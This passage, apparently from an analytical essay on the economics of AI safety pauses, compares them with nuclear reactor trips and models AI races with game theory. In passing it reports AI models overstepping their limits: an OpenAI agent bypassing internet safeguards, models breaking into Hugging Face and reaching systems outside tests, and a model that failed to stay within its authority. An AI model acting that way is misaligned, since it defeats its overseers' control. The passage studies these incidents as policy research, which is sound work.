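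Much of the improvement came from removing the causes of trips. Faults in the pumps and controls that supply water to the steam generators were a leading cause, so owners replaced unreliable controllers and redesigned systems in which the failure of one part could stop the plant. In 1983, after the automatic shutdown system failed twice at the Salem plant in New Jersey, the NRC told owners to have procedures for analysing every unplanned shutdown before restarting. These reviews also helped owners find recurring faults.

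Such repairs reduce spurious trips without moving the setpoint, because a steadier plant reaches it less often during normal operation.

Some changes did relax the protection, including the less frequent testing that the NRC accepted for Westinghouse reactors. Some plants also added a short delay before tripping on low water in the steam generators, so that a brief dip would not stop the reactor. We cannot tell from the number of trips alone how much each change contributed to the decline in trips. But if looser protection had caused most of it, we would expect serious events to become more common, and the NRC's count of significant events per reactor also fell.

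Reactor owners had less freedom than Uber to adjust the trigger instead of repairing the equipment, because important changes to reactor protection needed the NRC's approval. The cost of stopping still influenced decisions. In 2001 the owner of the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio persuaded the NRC to let it postpone an inspection shutdown by several weeks, and the inspection then found severe corrosion.

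An AI developer could follow the reactor owners' example by repairing unreliable evaluations and strengthening safeguards before it considers raising a pause threshold. But it would have far less experience to learn from than the US nuclear industry, which had about seventy reactors and several hundred automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s.

### Stops that never lead to an inquiry

The NRC's records cover both needed and needless reactor trips. Accident inquiries are a much less balanced sample, because they usually begin after people have died. They can show that a missed or delayed stop contributed to a disaster, but not how often companies stopped in time, or kept operating and turned out to be right. To judge how dangerous it was for Occidental to skip the summer shutdown, we would need to know how many other operators did similar work while producing and had no accident.

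Precautionary shutdowns happen, and some are very expensive. After the Piper Alpha disaster, five other fields linked to the platform shut down as a precaution, according to a paper on insurance (Redmond, 1990). Many years later, Claymore, by then operated by Talisman, had five serious leaks in eight weeks. Energy Voice reports that the Health and Safety Executive halted production with a prohibition notice because it feared Talisman had not done enough to prevent an explosion. Talisman lost production, but nobody can say whether the notice prevented a similar disaster.

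## What pauses have cost AI developers

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some work on new models because of safety or security concerns. Both have acknowledged that they lose ground to competitors when they slow down, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Most of the figures for estimating the cost come from Anthropic, which had to disclose its finances before it sold shares to the public in November.

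### What each kind of pause costs

A pause can delay the revenue from a new model, leave computers and staff without their planned work, and slow the developer's own research. If rivals keep going, it can also cost the developer its position in the market. The mix depends on what the developer halts:

| What stops | Revenue from the new model | Computers and staff | The developer's own research |
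|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Arrives later | Idle until they get other work | Continues with existing models |
| Internal use | Arrives later if staff needed the model to finish the product | Staff work without the model | Slows at once |
| Release | Stops until release | Mostly busy, since training is over | Continues if staff may use the model |

Existing models stay on sale in all three cases, so a training pause has little immediate effect on revenue. The loss comes months later, when the new model would have gone on sale. A release pause costs money within weeks, because the developer has already paid for the training and customers could be using the model.

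A pause in internal use mainly slows research. Anthropic told investors that its models now contribute to its own research and development, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer thezvi reads the company's business plan as depending on AI that improves AI, with rivals winning if Anthropic fails to build it. An internal pause would be expensive for a developer with that plan, even if no customer noticed. Anthropic has nevertheless promised a 14-day pause before it uses a new frontier model for research on improving later models.

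### The pauses of 2026

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training. Its models had earlier broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also shifted resources towards safety. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing for deployment. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for completing tasks. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

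In September an internal OpenAI model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, and Lotz reports that the company delayed training of its most powerful models. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI as also pausing evaluations and tool use by those models, which would have interrupted some internal work. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026). An open-ended pause like this probably costs more than a fixed one of the same length, because managers do not know how long they can lend people and computers to other projects.

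The same month, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to its flagship GPT-6 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, so it lost only what the newer version would have added.

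Anthropic suspended some of its security tests and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning after models in those tests reached real computer systems outside the test environment, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

Anthropic's *S-1*, the registration document it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, disclosed a longer delay. The company had put off pre-training a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data, and the weights are the numbers that result. Anyone who steals them can run a copy of the model without the developer's safeguards.

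On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* (2026) puts the delay at six weeks or more. The October and November disclosures may describe the same delay. If Anthropic had already waited more than a month by 26 October and then kept waiting until January, the delay would exceed three months and cost more than the estimates below.

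Anthropic has described the cost only in general terms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. That statement covers six years of decisions, so it doesn't show what this decision cost.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's S-1 has more than 90 pages on business risks. In it, the company warned that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, Hindustan Times reports. Anthropic also warned that its models might improve more slowly than those of rivals who take fewer precautions, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

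Anthropic also warned investors about missed alarms. It said that a serious safety incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models had not caused it. This gives Anthropic a reason to want its rivals to be careful. It is a weaker reason for Anthropic to pause, since a pause protects it only from incidents its own models would cause.

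Risk factors are weak evidence about the size of any cost. Investors can sue a company that failed to warn them of a risk, so its lawyers have reason to list even small ones. thezvi thinks the S-1 plays down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety, and takes it to mean that the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. Five weeks after filing it, Anthropic announced the delay to January on its own.

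Anthropic had revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) gives $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Revenue for the third quarter alone was about $16.8 billion. The 2025 figure is the most reliable, because US rules require audited annual accounts in an S-1 filing but allow unaudited accounts for part of a year.

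Anthropic also told investors that more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. This figure measures how fast customers upgrade, since many move from the previous model to the new one when it is released. If the new model had been late, most of them would presumably have kept paying for the old one, at least for a while, so the share of revenue that depends on new models must be smaller than 80%.

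The figure helps explain why a release pause can be expensive. If a model earns most of its money in its first six months, holding it back for six weeks may lose the developer almost a quarter of that time. The loss is smaller if the next model is also late, because the first then remains the developer's top model for longer.

### Estimating the cost of a six-week delay

Anthropic takes in $16.8 billion a quarter, or about $1.3 billion a week. Suppose that starting pre-training six weeks late delays its next model's release by six weeks. Anthropic would lose about $0.8 billion in revenue if the model raises revenue by 10%, or $2.3 billion if it raises revenue by 30%. Both percentages are guesses, and the loss would be greater if the business had grown by the release.

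Another way to estimate the cost is to assume that all of the company's growth slips by six weeks. Revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter. At that rate, a six-week delay leaves revenue about 16% lower at any given time, or $2.6 billion lower in a quarter that should have brought in $16.8 billion. The gap would remain in later quarters until Anthropic caught up or its growth slowed. This estimate is deliberately pessimistic because it treats growth as stopping completely for six weeks, while in practice Anthropic would keep finding customers for its existing models.

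The profit a developer loses in a pause depends on which costs it can avoid when revenue falls. Computing cost Anthropic 55% of its revenue in the first half of the year, according to The Indian Express. If the company could cut that expense in proportion to lost sales, a $2.6 billion loss of revenue would reduce profit by about $1.2 billion. However, the Wall Street Journal reports that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft for computing "regardless of actual usage". Under contracts like these, most of the lost revenue is also lost profit. A developer that commits to large fixed payments therefore makes its own pauses more expensive.

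Those contracts can also make idle computers look more expensive than they are. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI, one of its suppliers, about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). If a tenth of that capacity stood idle for six weeks, the rent on it would be about $430 million. But Anthropic owes the rent whether it pauses or not. A pause loses only the work the machines would have done, and a developer can usually use them for something else, such as serving customers or running safety experiments. OpenAI's decision in August to move resources towards safety paid for research that may make later models safer, some of which the company might have had to fund eventually anyway.

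We can put these estimates into the threshold formula, using the earlier invented example in which a missed alarm costs the developer $10 billion. If a false pause costs $0.8 billion, the developer should pause when the probability of danger is above about 7%. If it costs $2.6 billion, the threshold is 21%. If the $2.6 billion gap lasted for a year, the cost would pass $10 billion and the threshold would be above 50%. The threshold therefore depends much more on how long the developer stays behind than on what it loses during the six weeks.

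### How far six weeks sets a developer back

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests of AI models into a capabilities index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so six weeks of progress comes to about 1.6 points.

Epoch estimates that open models, which anyone can download for free, perform about as well as the best closed models did four months earlier. At the same rate of progress, four months is worth about 4.7 points. A six-week delay could therefore erase about a third of a leading developer's advantage over open models. The loss would probably be smaller, because a company that postpones pre-training can keep improving its existing models. Rivals may be waiting too. OpenAI had paused twice in the months before Anthropic's announcement, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was still in its evaluation period when thezvi wrote about the S-1.

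The gap between the leading companies is narrower, and the lead changes often. None of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has led the market for long, Yeni Şafak reports. thezvi judged that Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's during the third quarter, and that Claude Opus 5.5 then gave Anthropic the best product again. If leads last only months, a six-week delay can easily decide who is ahead at a given moment, but the company that falls behind also has a good chance of recovering with its next release.

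Anthropic's weak third quarter gives a rough idea of what it costs to fall behind. Its revenue growth slowed from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. Those percentages exaggerate the change, since doubling revenue gets harder as a company grows. In dollars, quarterly revenue rose by about $6.9 billion in the second quarter and $5.2 billion in the third, a difference of about $1.6 billion. Weaker models were only one possible cause. thezvi also mentions customers' concerns about how one model retained their data, and claims that demand is lower in summer.

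Some customers can switch AI models within months. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, the share of text traffic going to open models rose from 13% in April to over half in August, according to company figures cited by Yeni Şafak. Anthropic still received almost two-thirds of what customers spent on AI models there, so many users evidently moved large volumes of cheap work to open models and kept paying Anthropic for the rest. A pause did not cause this shift. Price probably had a lot to do with it, since Moonshot, a Chinese company, offers its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

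Other evidence suggests that established customers are harder to lose. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, estimates that a lead on benchmarks halves in six to twelve months, while the cost of switching suppliers lasts. Its analyst argues that companies have built Anthropic's coding tool so deeply into their procedures for testing and releasing software that a better rival model would not easily displace it. Taken literally, a half-life of six to twelve months means that a lead shrinks by 8% to 16% in six weeks.

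Anthropic's net revenue retention supports the same conclusion. For every $100 that customers spent a year ago, the same customers now spend about $900, including those who left or cut back. But demand for AI grew extremely fast over that year. If a customer increased its spending on Claude ninefold and on a rival twentyfold, the retention figure would look excellent even though Anthropic's share of that customer's spending had fallen.

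### What the share price shows

Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced the delay. They had closed at $91.88 the previous trading day and were trading at $98.85, 7.6% higher, when MarketBeat reported on them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO’s Federal AI Proposal* (2026) reports a larger rise, to $102.32, but is timestamped before trading ended.

Other factors could explain the increase, so it should not be credited to the delay. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was due to add Anthropic to some of them on 1 December, and funds that track those indexes would have to buy its shares. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reports that the price had already risen by about 11% on the Friday before the announcement and was up more than 3% before the market opened on Monday. In the same essay, Amodei also proposed federal legislation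 that could slow Anthropic's rivals as well. Investors had known since October that the company was delaying a model, so the price may already have reflected part of the bad news.

Even without these complications, one day's trading could not reveal a cost of the size estimated above. Suppose investors expected all of Anthropic's future profits to arrive six weeks late and valued money a year from now at 10% less than money today. The company's value should then fall by a little over 1%, or about $12 billion if it is worth $1 trillion. A fall that small would be impossible to pick out in a share price that had moved by 11% on the previous trading day. The shares had also opened strongly in November, fallen below their initial price and recovered, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026).

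The reaction is better evidence against a very large cost. If investors had thought the delay would cost Anthropic its place among the leading developers, the shares would probably have fallen despite the index change.

A delay can also bring commercial benefits. Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that other companies took more interest in the practice after candidates who had turned them down told them this. He describes a similar effect on customers. Amodei has an interest in making this claim, but it is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce and can choose their employer. Those benefits give a company a reason to present a delay as a sacrifice. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that Anthropic made the announcement while facing growing criticism from people concerned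 about AI safety, whom it had once counted as its closest allies.

Outsiders also cannot check when pre-training would have begun without a pause. Large projects often run late, and a developer that was not ready could describe an ordinary postponement as a safety measure. Anthropic, for example, expected SpaceXAI to finish delivering its computing capacity in December, just before the new start date. This may be a coincidence, and Anthropic may have had enough other computers. But if it needed that capacity to start, the delay would have cost it very little.

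### Whether any of the pauses was false

OpenAI's pauses in August and September came after its models had broken out of their restrictions, so the alarm was correct in that sense. But the pauses also removed the chance to find out whether further training would have led to serious harm. Similarly, OpenAI found in testing that GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority, but could not establish what the model would have done with millions of users.

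Anthropic's delay is harder to classify. Lotz reports that Amodei called it proactive and said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted it. If nobody would have tried to steal the weights, the delay was a false pause. It could still have been a sensible precaution, just as home insurance can be worth buying even if there is never a fire.

A developer that paused over security could gather evidence on whether the pause was needed by hiring specialists to attack its old defences before replacing them. If they reached the place where it would have stored the new weights, the danger was real in at least one respect, since a capable thief could have done the same. If they failed after a serious attempt, the pause was more likely to have been unnecessary. Either result would be better evidence than the absence of a theft. A comparable test is much harder to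 design when developers fear that a model will deceive them, because they cannot hire a specialist who is known to behave as the finished model would.

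## How competition raises the price of pausing alone

Pausing will cost Anthropic more and avert less of the danger if OpenAI and Google keep training than if they pause too. A developer therefore has more reason to join a pause that also binds its rivals than to pause alone.

People in the industry often say that competition keeps them from pausing alone. At Davos in January 2026, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes the exchange and reports that Amodei agreed but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". That summer, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition for an international framework to slow development, arguing that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's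 dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A company that wants to go fast anyway has a reason to blame its competitors, so the argument needs checking.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the simplest version of this competition, the prisoner's dilemma, in which two rivals each choose whether to race. If neither races, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing scores higher whatever the rival does, so both race and end up with 2 points instead of 3.

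Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this account. They argue that racing adds so much risk of catastrophe that it could make sense only against an opponent who is certain to race. If the lone racer's payoff is 2.5 points instead of 4, because it might destroy itself along with everyone else, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. The main disagreement is over whether a developer would still want to race if it knew its rival had stopped.

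### The original model of an AI race

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the paper's model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

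Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning, instead of watching someone else win, is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added *ε* to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take every precaution. With *μ* = 1, the chance of disaster is:

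| Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster) | 50% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 60% |

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information makes the race more dangerous. For two teams with an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each learns its own capability, and is also 67% if they learn each other's. When capabilities are public, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, so the leader gives up nearly all of them if a rival is close behind.

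Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, similarly find that when more firms divide a fixed pool of resources, the firms spend more of it on speed and less on safety. They also find that above a certain market size, firms race even though reaching their goal has a negative expected value.

*Racing to the Precipice* models teams that choose their safety level once and cannot react to each other, whereas a real developer can respond when it sees a rival slow down.

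### When fear of disaster sustains restraint

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they advance their AI capability at any moment, from zero (a pause) to one (racing). A safety level, representing the state of alignment research or society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed *g* between zero and one. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below that level. Above it, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits, and the hazard either rises with the gap between capability and safety or stays the same. If both firms start at the safety level, they can avoid the danger forever by advancing at speed *g*, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

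A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at the smaller rate *β* with its rival's. The results are easiest to follow when the hazard is a constant *λ* anywhere above the safety level. If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If a leader slows to speed *g* while its rival keeps racing, it gives up growth of (1 − *g*)*α*, since the rival's progress hurts it either way. Comparing these amounts with the hazard gives three regions:

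| Hazard | Equilibrium | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Only racing | The danger is too small to justify slowing down even together |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing | Both firms prefer pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race forever should race too |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Only pacing | A leader gains by slowing down briefly even if its rival never does |

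In an equilibrium here, neither firm can do better by changing only its own behaviour. When the hazard grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable, and the cutoffs stay the same.

The gap between the cutoffs measures what a firm loses by slowing down alone rather than with its rival. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, values from one of the paper's illustrations, two firms would rather pace together once the hazard reaches 0.5, but a leader would slow down alone only above 1. If the rival's progress hurt the firm more, with *β* = 1.8, the cutoff for pacing together would fall to 0.1 while the cutoff for slowing down alone stayed at 1, ten times as high.

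Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, because racing then gives a smaller lead over pacing. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts each cutoff by four-fifths.

Even in the highest region, slowing down alone works only for a firm that is ahead. The hazard depends on the more advanced firm, so if the two are level, the one that keeps going creates the full danger by itself. The pacing equilibrium also requires the leader to wait for its rival to catch up. If safety has fallen too far behind, both firms race even in this equilibrium, because their existing models would stay dangerous throughout a pause and safety would take too long to catch up.

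*Racing to Ruin*, the earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, models something closer to a pause threshold, because a firm that stops in its model stops permanently. In one example, the value of the market grows by about 30% per unit of a firm's own capability. If the two firms split the market evenly however capable they are, they stop when the hazard reaches 0.3. If the better model wins more of the market, they may keep going until the hazard reaches 0.8 (with the paper's market-share sensitivity parameter set to 1). Competition raises the hazard they accept even though each firm sees the hazard and its rival's moves perfectly.

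### Why hidden capabilities make pacing harder

Rivals often learn what a model can do only when its developer releases it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* includes a case in which new capabilities become visible, and start to affect profits and danger, only after a fixed delay. A firm that breaks an understanding to pace development can race unseen during that delay. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing, the firm has a lead that the rival cannot close.

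In the middle region, pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag before firms discover cheating is short enough. In the illustration with *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, suppose the discount rate is 3 and the hazard is constant. A unit of time is how long a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability. If the hazard is 0.9, the formula from Fudenberg and Koh allows a lag of up to about 0.61 units. If it is 0.6, a more moderate danger, the limit is about 0.09, so restraint holds only when firms discover cheating almost immediately. Pacing survives any lag above the upper cutoff and fails at every lag below the lower one.

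Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag. But rivals cannot match a training pause they do not know about. By the time Anthropic disclosed its delay in the S-1, rivals had missed more than a month in which they could have responded.

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that cannot restart once they stop, and each learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay. If the average delay is long enough, both may race until disaster strikes, because neither expects its own stop to be noticed in time. Faster detection can also discourage stopping, because each firm would prefer to stop second and loses less by waiting when it will quickly learn that the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the firms have only moderate trust in each other's rationality, speeding up detection can first destroy the equilibrium in which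 both stop early, then restore it as detection gets faster still.

These results can be reconciled with the finding in *Racing to the Precipice* that information makes races more dangerous, because the teams in that model learn only how close the race is and cannot respond to each other's choices. In the later models, firms can use information to reward restraint and respond to cheating. An evaluator could therefore help by confirming that a rival has paused, but might make the leader hurry by revealing that the rival is two weeks behind.

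### The prize and the shared danger

A developer races partly to win customers from rivals (the contest for the prize) and partly because much of the danger it creates falls on others (the hazard externality). These two effects of competition are easy to confuse, and Gan (2026) tries to measure them separately in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable, and they keep that share fixed throughout a "takeoff period". The period starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. If they survive, one wins a commercial prize. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning, and a one-year head start over a rival multiplies its odds of beating that rival by 2.5.

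Gan calculates how much one more month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard before a lab accepts it. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab, the month must remove 0.25 percentage points, just enough to compensate the labs for receiving their money later. A lab choosing for itself counts only a third of the hazard its own research adds, so it requires three times as much, or 0.75 points. Competition between labs adds another 7.5 points to that requirement. A racing lab therefore rejects a month of delay unless it removes about 8.3 points, 33 times as much as under the common rule.

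The labs' choices then lead to very different outcomes:

| What the labs take into account | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prize, and a third of the hazard they add (racing) | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize, and all of the hazard they add | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| No contest, and a third of the hazard they add | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
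| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(The 37 months come from putting the 3.1% share into Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

The common rule is close to a complete halt, but the labs still finish because their computing power doubles every six months. The rule maximises the labs' joint payoff, so it leaves out harm to the public and the benefits customers would get from better models. If the rule could delay arrival by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 47%.

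The share of the gap that the contest explains depends on which force Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap to the common rule. If Gan first makes the labs count all the hazard they add, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest explains 65% of the gap. The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives the prize three times as much weight relative to the danger.

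These figures describe a scenario, and nobody has measured most of the inputs. The 18 months, the 75% chance of catastrophe and the number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan assumes that the prize makes up half the value at stake, and sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs choose to use 50% of their computing power for research. The result shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain that choice if the other assumptions held, but it isn't independent evidence that the contest is that strong. Executives might also race because they underestimate the danger, in which case a weaker contest could explain the same choice.

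The hazard externality matters more when the danger is lower. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest explains 44% of the gap on average, based on 69% when Gan removes it first and 20% when Gan removes it second.

The calibration fails if the assumed risk is below about 11.8%, because the labs would then spend more than 50% on research even without a contest, and no contest would fit the assumed speed. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5% to 10%, below that limit. Those estimates are not directly comparable, since they do not assume a takeoff at full speed, and assuming one should raise them. But a reader who accepts a 10% risk for Gan's scenario cannot use the model to attribute the race to the contest.

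The calibration also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, though the contest may still be important then. When Gan keeps the contest's strength at its original value and shortens the period to 9 or 12 months, the labs put everything they can into research, and removing the contest still closes over 90% of the gap.

### What one developer's restraint achieves

Suppose one of the three labs cuts its research to the common rule's 0.06% and the others respond as they like. Gan finds that the others slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is only 27% of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it applied to everyone. Milder restraint does about as badly by comparison:

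| Research share of the restrained lab | Rivals' share | Chance of catastrophe | If all three labs did the same | Share of the reduction achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Most of the benefit comes directly from the lab's own restraint. If its rivals had stayed at 50%, the chance of catastrophe would have been about 61%, so their response accounts for only four of the 18 points. Gan shows that, for small changes in speed, rivals slow down if the prize is large enough relative to the rest of what they have at stake, and speed up if it is smaller.

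The restrained lab finishes about 49 months after its rivals. Under Gan's formula, its chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 1%. Its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, although it is much more likely to survive. Each rival's expected payoff roughly doubles, because the world is safer and the rival is more likely to win the prize.

A six-week delay costs far less. Under the same formula, it lowers a lab's chance of winning from 33.3% to 30.9%. If the prize were worth $1 trillion, those 2.4 percentage points would be worth about $24 billion, several times the revenue Anthropic might lose during the delay. This only illustrates how a small loss of position could outweigh lost sales, because the strength of the contest is a fitted number.

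### Can self-interest be enough?

Fudenberg and Koh find that a high enough hazard can make two selfish firms restrain themselves, but the labs in Gan's model keep racing at a 75% chance of catastrophe. The results differ because of several differences in the models' assumptions.

In Gan's model, labs choose one research share for the whole period, so they cannot reward a rival for slowing down or threaten to race if it cheats. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* can do both. The models also differ in who creates the hazard. In Gan's, every lab does, so when one stops, two-thirds of the original hazard remains unless its rivals respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's, only the leader does, so by slowing down it can remove the whole hazard until its rival catches up.

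Gan also adjusts the strength of the contest to keep the labs at 50% research at every level of danger, so the model cannot be used to test whether more danger would make them slow down. If the contest were held fixed, more danger would give each lab more reason to wait, as Fudenberg and Koh predict. The disagreement is about whether the danger is large enough to outweigh the prize, and neither paper has data that could settle it.

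*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some indirect evidence. The experiment paired participants, who repeatedly chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves increased a player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Contrary to the preregistered hypothesis, players chose the unsafe move about as often when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so.

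That pattern fits the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. The result in the paper's title is weaker, because the effect of race position was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113), and the researchers had not planned to test it. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment did not test the hazard externality.

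### What changes when the alarm can be wrong

Neither *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* nor Gan's paper models an alarm. In both, the firms know how dangerous each level of capability is, so they never pause by mistake and never have to decide how much evidence is enough to justify a pause. Both papers also leave out harm to anyone but the firms. Counting that harm would justify more restraint than the firms' joint profits do.

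A rough extension of Fudenberg and Koh's model shows what an alarm would add. Suppose a test leaves both firms believing that the hazard above the safety level is *λ* with probability *p* and zero otherwise. The expected hazard is then *pλ*. Pacing together is worthwhile if *p* exceeds (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)/*λ*, but slowing alone requires *p* to exceed (1 − *g*)*α*/*λ*. With *λ* = 2 and the earlier values of *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the thresholds are 25% and 50%. If the alarm is 40% likely to be right, each firm would slow down if it expected the other to, and neither would do so alone. (This ignores what the firms would learn by racing for a while and surviving.)

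In the earlier invented example, the two disadvantages of pausing alone also multiply each other's effect on the threshold. Suppose a pause costs the developer $2 billion whether or not the danger is real, and a shared pause would prevent its $10 billion share of the damage. It should join if the danger is at least 20% likely. If it pauses alone and averts only 27% as much damage (Gan's figure), the threshold rises to 74%. If it also loses $8 billion of business to rivals, the threshold is 370%, so it would never pause alone.

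If only one firm heard a fallible alarm, its rival would have to decide whether to believe a competitor that might benefit from exaggerating the danger. Even an honest mistake could end an understanding between them. In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, both firms race forever after any departure from the agreed speed, which, taken literally, includes a needless pause. In the version where the leader waits for its rival, a firm that paused briefly for a false alarm could catch up, so it would lose much less.

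The harm a lone pause prevents also depends on what the alarm is about. If a developer finds that its new model can help novices make a biological weapon, a rival's equally capable model may soon provide the same help even if the developer pauses. But OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authority. Rivals' models may have similar faults, but shelving Astra removed the danger from that model regardless of what rivals did. Competition still made the decision expensive.

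## How thresholds have been loosened, and when they have been tightened

A developer can make such expensive decisions rarer by revising its safety framework before an alarm goes off. Most thresholds are written descriptions rather than numbers, so the developer can loosen them by describing a more dangerous capability, requiring stronger evidence that a model has reached it, or counting only the risk its model adds to what rivals already offer. It can also make its duty depend on what competitors do, promise safeguards where it once promised a pause, or leave the decision to its executives. The published frameworks contain examples of all six changes.

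Some revisions have gone the other way, and developers have sometimes acted before they were sure that a model had crossed a threshold.

### Describing a more dangerous capability

Anthropic issued nine versions of its framework between September 2023 and July 2026. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had two thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the lower one, and by version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) the company had rewritten the other:

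| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
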